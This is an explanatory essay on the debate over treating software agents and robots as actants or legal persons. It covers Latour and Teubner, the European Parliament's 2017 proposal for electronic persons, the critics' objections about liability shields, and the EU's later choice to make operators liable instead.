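# Objections to treating AI systems as actants and legal persons: responsibility and liability shields

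## From Latour's actants to a legal status for software, up to 2010

Since the early 1990s, lawyers and social theorists have argued over whether software that acts without step-by-step human instruction should have a legal status of its own. The question arises in practice when a program concludes a contract that no human has read, or causes a loss that nobody foresaw, and a court has to decide whom the contract binds or who pays for the loss. One argument for a separate status draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who counted things as well as people as participants in an action. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner took up this idea in 2006 and argued that the law could treat software agents as actors. Critics answer that such a status would mainly protect the people who build and run the software, because a claim against the program would not reach them.

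A legal person is any entity to which a legal system assigns rights or duties. Every human being is one, and so is a company, which can own a building, sign a lease and be sued, although it has no body and acts only through its directors and staff. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) adds associations, trusts and even ships, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human guardians to act in its name. The status has little to do with moral standing. As the paper remarks, nobody can seriously argue that a ship is a moral person. Legislators grant the status because it is useful, and they attach conditions. A company usually has to register publicly and often has to show a minimum of capital, so that its trading partners do not find themselves dealing with an entity that cannot pay. These conditions matter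 because the status also protects shareholders. Creditors of a limited company can claim the company's assets but not, as a rule, those of its shareholders.

### The gun and the person who holds it

Latour developed actor-network theory with Michel Callon and John Law for sociology, not for the courts. The theory explains events by tracing the ties among people and things. Because English speakers tend to keep the word "actor" for humans, Latour borrowed "actant" from semiotics, the study of signs, to mean anything, human or not, that changes what other actors do. A speed bump is an actant because drivers slow down for it to protect their suspension, whatever they think of the speed limit.

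His best-known example is a gun. In *Pandora's Hope*, where he reworked his 1994 essay *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1999) argued that both sides of the American gun control debate wrongly assumed that a person and a gun each have a fixed character before they come together. Campaigners for gun control say that "guns kill people", meaning that the weapon turns a law-abiding citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that "people kill people" and regards the gun as a neutral tool that only makes a killing quicker.

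Latour broke the encounter between a person and a gun into steps. Someone is angry and wants revenge but is not strong enough to take it, so they pick up a gun. The person and the gun now form a composite agent. This agent may return to the person's original aim, in which case the gun was just a tool, or it may follow the use for which the gun was built. More often, Latour thought, a new aim appears that belonged to neither. For example, someone who meant only to injure now wants to kill. The gun changes too, since a gun pointed at somebody is a different object from a gun in a drawer. Latour described both changes in the same vocabulary, a rule for humans and non-humans that he called symmetry. He called the pair a hybrid actor and concluded that responsibility for the action "must be shared among the various actants".

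In the chapter, that sentence is a rule for explaining events, though a lawyer may read it as a ruling on blame. Whether symmetry weakens human responsibility became a separate dispute after 2018. Latour denied that he wanted to take machines for social actors. He also placed purposeful action in institutions, not in objects or in humans on their own, and wrote that airlines fly and Boeing 747s do not. For someone injured in a crash, that points towards the airline and does not require the aircraft to become a defendant.

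### Teubner's reasons for personifying software

Teubner took the legal step in *Rights of Non-humans?* (2007), the lecture version of an article published in the *Journal of Law and Society* in 2006. The lecture began with the rats of Autun, which a French church court summoned in 1522 for eating the barley crop. The rats won by default after their advocate delayed the court with procedural arguments. Teubner used the story to argue that the range of legal actors has widened and narrowed over the centuries as societies changed how they organised themselves, so the present limit to humans and their organisations may change again.

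Teubner built on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that an entity becomes an actor when a social system, such as the market or the law, attributes actions to it, not because it has a mind or a soul. Luhmann applied this idea only to companies and states, which he saw as chains of communications. Teubner found no compelling reason to limit it to them.

Why would anyone personify a thing at all? Teubner's answer is that it helps people cope with uncertainty. Faced with something whose workings they cannot see, they cannot tell which causes will produce which effects. If they treat it as a partner, they exchange that uncertainty for another, namely how the partner will react to what they do, and this one they can handle by acting, watching and adjusting. Three presumptions support the exchange:

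- **Black box:** people give up on the thing's insides and learn from how it responds to them.
- **Double contingency:** each side's choices depend on the other's.
- **Addressability:** people can speak to the thing and it can answer, as though it understood.

Teubner called these fictions. He did not think that the software of his day understood anything.

Teubner argued that software cannot be fully addressable in the way a company is, because a company has people communicating inside it. Latour's concept of the actant allowed him to set a lower requirement. He dropped reflection, empathy and understanding and kept only double contingency, for which a thing need only be unpredictable. His example was a game against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A player copes by treating the computer as an opponent with alternative moves, and can leave open whether its moves were determined all along.

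Teubner then narrowed the class again, because he thought successful interaction also requires some capacity for "proto-meaning", a term he left undefined. Koops and colleagues took it to mean understanding in a purely functional sense, as when a dog lies down on command without knowing any English. Adaptable software agents and domesticated animals meet this requirement, but Latour's gun does not. Although both authors use the word "actant", Teubner's candidates for personhood are a small subset of Latour's actants, so an objection to legal standing for guns or speed bumps does not apply to Teubner's position.

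Because an unpredictable program still cannot argue a case or negotiate a settlement, Teubner turned to the hybrid, an association of humans and non-humans that acts as one unit. The program contributes its unpredictability and the people contribute their ability to communicate. He answered the objection that this is just the humans again by comparing the hybrid to a company. Managers visibly act, but they do so for the company, whose preferences are not simply theirs. People in a hybrid likewise act for the association, and the steady influence of the software gives the association preferences that none of them had alone. Conflicts of interest would follow, as they do in companies, and he looked to similar remedies, such as directors' duties and limits on what the entity may do. The law can then make the hybrid a juridical person with the capacity to act, rights, duties and liability.

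The argument relies heavily on the comparison with companies, but the comparison is incomplete. A company has assets, often a minimum of capital, and directors whom a court can hold to their duties. Teubner said that a hybrid could be liable but did not say where the money would come from. He also moved between giving legal status to the association of people and software and giving it to the electronic agents themselves. The difference matters a great deal to an injured party, because the human members are at least part of the entity liable for the loss if the association is the legal person, but not if the program alone is.

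### Contracts that no human being read

Teubner's main legal evidence came from contract law. Even before the internet, it was unclear where the meeting of minds lay when a passenger bought a ticket from a machine on a streetcar. Some German jurists held that entering into a standard transaction was enough to create a contract. Others denied that there was a contract and said the passenger owed the same price under the law of unjust enrichment.

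The puzzle was harder when both sides of a deal used computers. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the US states, allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Another rule covers contracts between an electronic agent and a human. The same wording appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* section and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, which was still in force in March 2026. According to Teubner, the purpose was to stop a party from escaping a contract by claiming it never intended to make one.

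The contract binds the principal, the person or company on whose behalf the program runs, even when the program has learned from experience and done something the principal never planned. Teubner read this rule as legal recognition of actants, but it is equally consistent with the simpler view that software is a tool and whoever uses it is responsible for what it does. Teubner himself conceded in a footnote that computers are not parties to these contracts, and that the open question is whether they act as agents, or something like agents, for a human principal. Section 14 is good evidence that contracts don't require human awareness, but because it makes these contracts binding without giving software a status of its own, it is weak evidence that software needs one.

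How lawyers classify the program does make a difference when it malfunctions. Under German law, Teubner noted, an owner whose program counts as mere property has to live with the bad bargain, because a computer's error is then a slip in calculation and gives no right to rescind. If the rules on agency apply by analogy, a mistake by the program might count as a mistake by a human agent would. Opinions on liability for damage were further apart:

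| Position in the German debate | Consequence for the operator |
|---|---|
| A computer error is force majeure, an event beyond anyone's control | No liability, apart from human error |
| The program is a tool, and all its actions are the operator's | Strict liability, harsher than for the acts of human staff |
| The program resembles an employee, and there is a standard for what such a system should be able to do | Vicarious liability when the program falls below the standard |

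Teubner was most interested in the analogy with the employee, because it creates a duty of care for the machine's performance. It also leaves the operator to pay for any damage.

### Degrees of status, and a warning

Teubner disagreed with Latour about who admits new actors. Latour imagined one collective in which scientists, politicians and other professions decide together. Teubner thought that law, politics, science and the economy each apply their own criteria, so an entity can be an actor in one and not in another. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, labour unions were a force in politics but had no legal standing, while the corporations they faced were full legal persons. Likewise, a trading program may be an important actor in a market without being one in politics or religion.

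He thought legal status, too, came in degrees. Lawyers already distinguish between interests, partial rights and full rights, and between limited and full capacity to act. They have separate rules for agency, representation and trust, and several forms of collective responsibility. A legislator could use these distinctions to give a program, for example, only the power to conclude contracts for someone else. Rejecting full personhood for software does not by itself mean rejecting such a limited status.

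Teubner ended the lecture more pessimistically than its argument would suggest. He wrote that legal status protects animals from human society, but he expected personifying electronic agents to create "aggressive new action centers" against which society must defend itself. He had already pointed to trading programs whose automatic reactions had threatened a new stock market crash. He closed by asking, without answering, whether humans could regain control of transactions run by electronic agents. He made detailed proposals on liability only from 2018 onward.

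### Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle in 2010

The technology regulation scholar Koops, the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt and the mathematician David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle asked whether a new legal person would solve problems without creating bigger ones. Their "accountability gap" covers two problems that are easily confused. Sometimes the law is clear about who is responsible, but nobody can find that person at reasonable cost, as when a seller on eBay hides behind a pseudonym. In other cases, the software behaves in ways that no one could have foreseen, and nobody may be responsible under existing rules. Later writers use "responsibility gap" only for this second problem. A new legal person does little to solve the first problem unless a register identifies its owner or it has money of its own.

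In 1996 Curtis Karnow suggested a registry of certified software agents, with insurance that would pay even where no court could establish a legally relevant cause. In 2003 and 2004 Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner proposed a "Ltd. Agent", a program entered in a public register with a stated limit on its liability. Trading partners could check whether it was solvent, and owners could cap their losses from software they had little direct influence over. Critics of liability shields object to this cap, which was meant to make the proposal attractive.

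Koops and colleagues concluded that interpreting and extending existing law worked well enough for the software of 2010. A court can treat an owner's general intention to use a program as the intention behind each contract the program makes. An owner worried about unpredictable behaviour can set up a corporation to serve as the program's principal. The paper gives this last suggestion only one sentence, but it means that people could already put a legal entity between themselves and their software without the law recognising a new kind of person.

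For the medium term, they considered limited personhood with strict liability. A registered agent would keep a small commission on each transaction and use it, along with insurance, to pay damages regardless of fault. They reported that most writers on the subject expected something like this sooner or later, particularly for contracts. They thought full personhood made sense only for an entity with self-consciousness, which no machine then had.

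They also had doubts about the middle course. Programs that change form and move across networks may be hard to identify, so a claim against the agent could fail, and the victim would be even worse off if the principal were no longer liable. In their scheme, limited personhood did not extend to crime. The agent might owe compensation under private law, but a human being, a corporation or a public body would have to answer the criminal charge.

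## The case against electronic persons, 2017 to 2020

Law journals had discussed a legal status for machines before the idea appeared in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. In that text, members asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law on liability for robots and to consider "all possible legal solutions" while preparing it. Paragraph 59 listed six, the last of which, 59(f), was a specific legal status for robots "in the long run". Under this option, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become electronic persons, "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

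The European Parliament adopted the text by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, but it was a non-binding request to the Commission. The law firm Dentons pointed out that the Commission could refuse it as long as it gave reasons. Even if the Commission had agreed to everything, it would only have had to study electronic persons alongside the other options. Under paragraph 56, responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot, at least for the present.

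Members worried about a responsibility gap, since a robot that learns from its own experience might cause harm that no manufacturer, owner or user could have foreseen. An earlier draft had stated that autonomy made the ordinary rules insufficient and called the legal status of robots a "fundamental question". Parliament softened both passages before the vote, but another recital still stated that the traditional rules would not suffice once robots made autonomous decisions.

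Two details received little attention in the debate that followed. Parliament wanted a "smart robot" to have at least a minor physical support, so the trading programs that had worried Teubner would probably have fallen outside the scheme. Paragraph 59(c) also suggested limited liability for the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user of a robot if they paid into a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. This would cap what humans owe without creating a new legal person. Parliament restricted the idea somewhat by saying that, except for damage to property, the future law should not reduce compensation merely because a non-human had caused the harm. Still, anyone who feared that the people behind robots would bear too little liability had as much reason to examine 59(c) as 59(f).

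### Bryson, Diamantis and Grant on legal fictions

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the most developed reply the same year, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. They accepted that the law could make a robot a person, because they saw legal personality as a fiction, as it already is for companies. They therefore asked whether the step would serve the purposes of the legal system. They took these to be advancing the interests of the persons the law already recognises and enforcing weighty moral rights, with humans taking priority when equally weighty rights conflict.

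The fiction of legal personhood can also be granted in part, which matches Teubner's view that legal status comes in degrees. When the International Court of Justice advised in the 1940s that the United Nations could bring a claim against a state, it added that this did not make the UN a state. American companies have nearly every constitutional right, but not the right against self-incrimination. A law that simply declared robots to be "persons" would therefore settle very little, and courts would have to work out the rest case by case.

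Their third point was that rights and duties can exist on paper but be unenforceable in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, which has some force because the constitution also lets anyone in the country sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 private citizens used it to stop a provincial road scheme that was damaging a watershed. Duties also need a procedure for enforcing them. More than half a century after the court's advice, it became accepted that the UN could be responsible for its own breaches of law, but there is still no reliable way to sue it.

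The authors thought that any plausible test of moral standing would exclude the robots of 2017, and that people were free not to build robots that would pass one. They therefore saw no moral obligation to robots to weigh against the dangers of granting them personhood, and they identified two such dangers.

The first danger is that people could use robots as liability shields. If a robot can owe damages in its own name, people will have a reason to give it the activities most likely to end in a lawsuit. The second danger arises when nobody is directing the robot. A company has people behind it who manage its disputes and might be made to answer for it. A robot that has run without instructions since it was switched on may have no one, and it is unclear who would represent it in court or how it would pay damages. The law could make its creators put funds into an account at the start, but the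 account could run out, and then no claim could be enforced against the robot. An insolvent human being can still apologise or go to prison, but the authors thought neither would be available, or would satisfy anybody, in the case of a robot.

### The Tin Council and the limits of veil-piercing

The law already has a remedy for liability shields called veil-piercing, in which a court looks past a legal entity and holds the people behind it liable. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubted that victims could count on it. In their favourable example, a 1920s arbitration between Britain and the United States, the arbitrators looked behind the Cayuga tribe to its individual members because the tribe was a legal entity in New York State but not in international law. However, the treaty that set up the arbitration expressly required them to apply principles of equity, and a court without such an instruction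 may feel unable to do the same. Where the law allows veil-piercing, judges use it cautiously. The American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared it to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

The main precedent in the article is the International Tin Council, which a group of states created by treaty to intervene in the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily, the price of tin collapsed, and in 1985 the Council stopped trading. It owed hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Quimbee's summary of *J. H. Rayner v. Department of Trade and Industry*. Banks and metal traders found that the Council had nothing worth suing for, so they sued its member states.

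The House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected the creditors' claims on 26 October 1989 in *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v International Tin Council*. An order of 1972 had made the Council a legal person in the United Kingdom, so the judges held that the Council, not the states, was the party to the contracts. They found no basis for making the states pay its debts. The creditors had cited no helpful precedent, because nobody had litigated over an entity quite like the Council before. They had no recourse unless the states chose to pay. Bryson and her co-authors expected electronic persons to leave their victims in the same position, and called such a person a potential "legal black hole".

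The parallel is imperfect. The treaty behind the Council had never become part of British law, and the judges added that even if international law had made the states liable, a British court could not have enforced that liability. The owner of a delivery robot would have no such protection. A statute on electronic persons could also say in advance when the owner has to pay, and the authors urged lawmakers to provide for this. The case does support a narrower warning that if a legislature creates a new kind of person without specifying who must pay the debts it cannot, the courts may not supply a rule themselves. Robots could be worse than the Council in one respect, because the Council's creditors were professionals who had chosen to deal with it, whereas a pedestrian hit by a robot has had no chance to check whether it can pay.

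No electronic person existed in 2017, so the whole argument is a prediction, though a reasonable one, based on other entities. The authors concluded that the law should ensure that purely synthetic entities never become persons, but this is hard to sustain given their second point, that legal personality is divisible. They said that a full treatment would go through each right and duty in turn, but they did not do this. If personality is divisible, a legislator could choose the limited status that Teubner had in mind for contracts and shield nobody, by leaving every resulting debt with the program's principal.

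The problem arises when the robot owes the money instead of a human, which is how paragraph 59(f) could be read. The argument holds up well against that proposal, except that the article mentions insurance only for floods and fires. Parliament's first option was compulsory insurance, as with cars, and an insurer's promise to pay does not run out the way a deposit does. Someone would still have to pay the premiums, and economists only later modelled whether owners would fund such entities properly.

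### The open letter of April 2018

By early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first strategy on artificial intelligence. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of the French research organisation CNRS, feared the strategy might include legal personality for robots. In *AI and Robotics*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign an open letter against such a status, for which she already had more than 100 names.

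Reports of the number of signatories vary because people kept signing the letter, which is dated 5 April 2018 according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). On 11 April, Delcker's *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (2018) reported 156 experts from 14 countries, the figure that most news stories repeated. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, which printed the whole letter, gave 220. The count had reached 257 by 8 June, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog.

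The signatories first disputed the proposal's premise that damage caused by self-learning robots would be impossible to attribute to anyone. They thought people who believed this overestimated even the most advanced robots, misunderstood unpredictability and self-learning, and were partly influenced by science fiction. They were judging the machines of 2018, so their objection weakens as machines improve.

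They then took three existing models on which a robot's status might be based, and rejected each:

| Model | The signatories' objection |
|---|---|
| Natural person, meaning a human being | The robot would acquire human rights, such as dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights |
| Legal entity, such as a company | A company has human beings behind it to represent and direct it, and a robot does not |
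| Trust, in which one party manages assets for the benefit of another | Trusts are complicated, would not settle who is liable, and still need a human trustee in the last resort |

The first objection is the weakest, because hardly anyone was asking for human rights for robots. Mady Delvaux, the member of the European Parliament who led the work on the proposal, said that the robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. Bryson and her co-authors had argued that legal personality is divisible, and if so, a robot could have a duty to pay damages without a right to citizenship. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the reasoning was circular, because it amounted to saying that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. He agreed with the signatories that the robots of the time had no moral standing, but objected to ruling it out for later ones.

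The objection about companies is more interesting, but it fits poorly with the rest of the letter. If humans can always be found when a robot causes damage, then there are humans behind the robot, and a statute could appoint some of them to represent it. Teubner's hybrid was close to this, but the signatories did not consider that possibility. They also complained that a trust would still need a human trustee. This only shows that a trust would be a roundabout way of arriving at a responsible human, and to someone worried about accountability, having a trustee is an advantage.

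The letter does not contain the objection it is best known for, that personhood would let manufacturers escape responsibility. Nevejans and others made that argument in interviews. She told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who also signed the letter, called Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to escape their responsibility. He also told Raconteur that it makes no sense to hold computer code responsible for its output when it understands nothing of what it has done. This second objection would not persuade a defender of corporate personality, since a company as such understands nothing either.

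Delcker reported that some manufacturers and their affiliates supported electronic personhood, but others in the industry did not. When the draft resolution appeared in 2016, Patrick Schwarzkopf of the German engineering association VDMA said that a legal framework with electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that it would be bureaucratic and would stunt robotics (Fortune, 2016). This division weakens Sharkey's charge about the industry's motive more than his prediction about the effect, because a liability shield could have benefited even manufacturers who never lobbied for one.

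One signatory explained their reasons on the RENFORCE Blog after a seminar in Utrecht on 28 May 2018. Participants had questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status, because it would mean a new body of European civil law. Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. The signatory found this definition unworkable, because somebody has to build every robot, and even the *Game of Life*, a simple mathematical simulation, could be said to take decisions by following its rules. Two speakers at the seminar added that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in what a robot did. The signatory thought that Parliament should have drafted 59(f) more cautiously, after much more thorough study, but did not conclude that machines should never have legal status.

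The 2017 article does not cite Latour or Teubner, and the open letter does not name them. Both reject the conclusion that robots should be legal persons, but neither disputes the premise that a non-human can be an actant. A reader could accept everything Latour wrote about the gun and still sign the letter. The signatories came closest to Teubner's argument when they played down the unpredictability of robots, but he required only that a program be unpredictable to the person dealing with it, as Deep Blue was to its opponent.

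### What the EU decided

The Commission published its strategy on 25 April 2018. It also set up the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* in November 2019. The group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for purposes of liability. It thought that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally results from a risk that an existing person or company can answer for, and that where it does not, new laws aimed at individuals would work better than a new category of person.

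The group cited the open letter as evidence of how controversial the idea was, but its own objection was financial. It reasoned that a legal person could in theory have only duties, but that this would be useless in practice because damages have to come out of somebody's assets. If a fully autonomous car were itself liable, for example, someone would have to insure it or give it assets. If those fell short, the victims would pursue whoever benefited from running the car, which the group called "piercing the electronic veil". If the assets matched the compensation available under existing rules, making the car a person would be a mere formality.

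Bryson and her co-authors had feared that courts would pierce the veil too rarely. The experts expected claimants to keep trying to pierce it, so that the new status would produce more litigation without more compensation. Their dilemma perhaps overlooks one benefit. A car with its own insurance policy and entry in a public register would give victims a single party to claim against, which helps when the owner, the manufacturer and the software supplier all blame one another. But compulsory insurance can provide the same benefit without making the car a person, so the group's conclusion still holds.

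The experts recommended changing the liability of people and companies instead of giving machines legal personality. Someone who operates a risky system, such as a delivery robot, in a public space should pay for the damage it causes regardless of fault. When a machine does the work of a human assistant, its operator should be liable as an employer would be for the assistant. In the report's example, a surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen, although the hospital has taken every precaution. The hospital should still compensate the patient if it would have been liable for a human surgeon's comparable misconduct. The machine has to perform as well as a human assistant or, once such machines outperform people, as well as comparable technology on the market.

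This closely resembles the employee analogy that had interested Teubner most in the German debate, and it works without giving the machine legal status. The experts said only that legal personality was not needed "currently", and they took no position on questions of company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a board.

Parliament dropped its own idea the following year. In its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted on 20 October, Parliament stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, since the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The vote was 626 in favour and 25 against, with 40 abstentions, a far wider margin than in 2017. A parliamentary committee took the same position on patents in the European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, recommending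 that only humans should count as inventors.

Members still accepted that the gap they had worried about in 2017 was real, and that it might be very difficult or even impossible to trace a harmful act back to a specific human input or design decision. They proposed to stop requiring this and instead hold liable whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk, much as a car owner is liable. Where several operators share control, the victim should be able to claim the full amount from any of them. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, and operators of other systems would be presumed to be at fault.

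Like the 2017 text, this was a request to the Commission, with a draft regulation attached. The draft also capped compensation at a level "significantly lower" than the cap in the EU's product liability rules, on the ground that it covered harm to a single person from a single operation, not harm from a whole line of defective products. Victims could still bring a separate claim against the producer of a defective system, but the draft gave human operators the limit on liability that critics had expected electronic personhood to create.

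## Whether calling software an actor weakens human responsibility, 2018 to 2022

The opponents of electronic persons had left aside the idea that a program can be an actor, but lawyers, sociologists and philosophers in Germany took it up after Teubner returned to the subject in 2018. One worry was that if courts speak of software as acting, the people behind it will seem less responsible. Sociologists had already argued over whether things such as scallops and door closers can act.

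### Describing things and blaming them

In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) attacked two well-known studies. Callon had described scallops in a French bay as parties to a negotiation with fishermen and marine biologists, and Latour had described an automatic door closer as doing the job of a porter. Collins and Yearley objected that sociologists cannot find out for themselves what a scallop does, so they have to take the biologists' word for it and give up their independence from the scientists they study.

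In *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) took their critics to be accusing them of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. Roughly, naturalism is the view that nature settles scientific disputes by itself, and technical determinism is the view that technology dictates how society develops. Latour and Callon replied that their approach was the only way out of a difficulty their critics had created for themselves.

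The quarrel was about who is entitled to say what a thing did, not who should pay for the damage. But a similar question arises in court, where a judge who wants to know what a program did usually depends on engineers, some of whom may work for the defendant.

The anthropologist Alf Hornborg came closer to the question of blame, arguing in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017) that scholars can expose exploitative power relations only if they keep subjects and objects apart. In *Subjects versus Objects* (2019), he traced the opposing idea of "distributed" agency back to Latour. They disagree partly about words, since Latour counts anything that affects what others do as an actant. But Hornborg also had a political reason for his wording, because he wanted the people who profit from an object to remain visible.

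Symmetry as a method requires an investigator to describe the pilot and the faulty sensor in the same vocabulary, but it does not determine whether the pilot, the airline or the manufacturer owes compensation. Lawyers routinely separate what caused a harm from who must pay for it. For example, a worn brake may have caused a crash, and the garage that passed the car as safe may have to pay. An argument from the description to a verdict on blame needs the further premise that everything that contributes to an outcome deserves a share of the blame. Latour's remark about sharing responsibility among the actants comes close to this premise, but his account of the gun does not establish it.

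Hornborg's warning still applies to the way people use the vocabulary. A bank that tells a customer "the algorithm decided" uses it to end the conversation. Someone who traced the ties as patiently as Latour recommended would ask who bought the algorithm, who set its thresholds and who skipped the tests, and would probably identify more people who share responsibility than before.

### Teubner's route from the program to its operator

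*Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (Teubner 2018) proposed a legal status for software agents that stops well short of full personhood. Teubner (2019) set out the argument in a short version on Verfassungsblog, a German legal blog, and his critics then answered it. Most German private lawyers thought existing law was sufficient, but Teubner thought it left a responsibility gap that would widen as people delegated more decisions to software.

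Teubner distinguished three risks and proposed a legal response to each. The autonomy risk arises when a single program makes a decision that nobody could foresee, and he proposed giving such a program limited legal capacity. The association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. He proposed treating the software as a member of a human-machine association, the hybrid of his earlier lecture. The network risk arises when many programs interact and nobody can identify the one that caused the harm. He thought personification fails here because there is no definite thing to personify. Instead, the law should define a risk pool and make everyone whose actions fall within it liable, whether or not they agreed to join.

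His test for autonomy had become more exact since 2006. A program acts autonomously in the legal sense if it has to choose between alternatives, chooses by optimising several criteria, and behaves in ways its programmer can correct but cannot predict or explain afterwards. The program does not need to be able to learn without help.

The practical purpose of the status is clearest in contract law. Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, someone who uses a human helper to perform a contract is liable for the helper's breaches. According to Teubner, the prevailing view was that software cannot be such a helper. An operator who can show that they did nothing wrong themselves therefore owes nothing, and the customer bears the loss. Teubner called this unequal treatment, because the customer would have a claim if a clerk had made the same mistake. With partial legal capacity, the program could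 count as a helper and its operator would have to pay.

This settles who pays, which Teubner's 2006 argument had left open. It also means that the status exposes the operator to liability instead of shielding it, because the claim passes through the program, which needs no assets of its own. But Teubner assumed that only something with legal capacity can be a helper in this sense. The EU's expert group recommended much the same liability in 2019 without giving machines any status, so a legislature evidently doesn't need to grant one. The status is most useful to judges who have no new statute and must apply the existing code.

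Teubner rejected strict liability for the operator, the solution most other writers favoured. Strict liability is designed for things that are dangerous but lawful to use, and it applies whether or not anyone acted wrongly. He argued that the danger with software is a wrong decision, so a court has to ask whether the decision was unlawful. He added that strict liability rules usually exclude purely financial losses, the kind a trading or purchasing program is most likely to cause.

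### Auer's objections and Bora's defence

The legal theorist Marietta Auer replied on the same day in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (Auer 2019), arguing that partial legal capacity was neither necessary nor suitable for the risks Teubner had described. She began with his statement that software agents "actually" appear as actors, for which he had cited actor-network theory and systems theory. In her view, scholars use the models in these theories to question the usual boundaries between persons and things, but modeling a program as an actor does not make it one.

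Teubner could answer that being an actor is a matter of social attribution, for companies as much as for programs. Auer anticipated this reply, arguing that even if people and programs do form a communicating system, the system need not be a legal person. A manufacturer is subject to product liability whatever its legal form, and does not acquire legal capacity by being liable. If every genuine system needed a legal status, ecosystems and communities of plants and animals would need one too, and she remarked that she would rather give it to forests, ponds and tidal flats. This is her best argument, because she can make it without disputing Teubner's sociology, by denying only that the law has to follow it.

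Auer also thought that Teubner had stretched the word "autonomy". In private law it means a person's ability to shape their own affairs, for example by making binding contracts. Unpredictable decisions by software are a technical risk like those in construction planning and road traffic, which are not treated as a reason to give a bridge legal capacity. Teubner had accused his opponents of contradicting themselves, arguing that if delegating decisions to algorithms violates human dignity, they should ban the practice instead of pretending that it doesn't happen. Auer replied that there was nothing to ban, because in the legal sense only humans were making the decisions.

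Auer's fourth objection concerned incentives. A human agent who signs a contract without authority may be personally liable, and this threat discourages people from doing so. The threat of a claim against its assets, real or fictitious, does not deter software. Auer wrote that it would be more efficient to program the software not to exceed its authority, which should be easy at the level of intelligence Teubner assumed. This is too optimistic, because programmers cannot reliably rule out behaviour they cannot predict. The objection is sound against a scheme in which the program itself owes the money, but much weaker against Teubner's, where the operator pays and can respond by testing more, supervising more closely or using the program less.

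Finally, Auer denied that an uncompensated loss is a problem in itself. Private law awards damages only as an exception. Most losses are accidents in which nobody has done anything wrong, and the person who suffers the loss bears it, partly so that others are not afraid to act. A responsibility gap alone is therefore not a reason for liability. But Teubner had given a further reason, which is that a customer loses a claim when the firm replaces its clerk with a program. Auer answered that rules on liability for helpers make no sense when the threat of having to reimburse the principal cannot deter the helper. This answer overlooks another common justification for such rules, that whoever profits from using a helper should also pay for the helper's mistakes.

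The sociologist of law Alfons Bora defended Teubner the next day. In *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2019), he disputed the common view that humans "ultimately" make every decision. He described an almost collusive relationship between programmer, program and operator, in which each human can show that they took all the required care, so responsibility disappears into the program. He thought the solution was to recognise the software as an address for communication and attribute the decision to it.

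Bora reversed the usual accusation by arguing that refusing to call software an actor lets people escape responsibility. He was right that a fault rule can have this effect when several careful people each contribute a little to the harm. However, his argument shows only that a claim must be directed at someone or something. A statute can meet that need by naming the operator, who, unlike the program, has money to pay the claim. Bora left the legal details to the lawyers and called himself an interested spectator of their debate.

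Bora's support for Teubner did not depend on Latour. He cited with approval the sociologist Florian Muhle, who had criticised actor-network theory for leaving its concept of an actor empty. He preferred to look at how communication produces its addressees, for instance through words like "I" and "you", whose reference changes with the speaker. He was also uneasy about speaking of "action" in computer networks, where there may be no actor to attribute it to. He suggested that the law constructs a point at which to stop asking who was responsible, much as a draughtsman constructs a vanishing point.

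### Moral responsibility and the duty to pay

Philosophers objected on different grounds. Misselhorn (2018) distinguished full moral agency from functional morality in *Programmierte Moral*, a set of lecture slides from March of that year. Full moral agency involves consciousness, free will and the capacity to reflect on moral reasons and justify oneself, and so far only humans have it. An artificial system can have functional morality, meaning that it does something functionally equivalent to acting morally. Misselhorn's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht* (2019) joined the debate on Teubner's article, calling the article pathbreaking and examining its concepts of agency and responsibility. Under her earlier distinction, a program could decide and cause harm without deserving blame for it.

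Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020), in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*, argued against electronic persons. Their main target was Andreas Matthias, who wanted to make some learning machines liable under both civil and criminal law. Matthias thought that even a chess program met his main conditions, because it has intentions, responds to reasons and has second-order desires (desires about its own desires). Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin rejected all three claims. They argued that saying the program "wants" a square is a figure of speech, like saying a thermostat "notices" the temperature. The program's reasons come from its makers. And choosing a sequence of moves in order to win is choosing a means to an end, not judging one's own desires.

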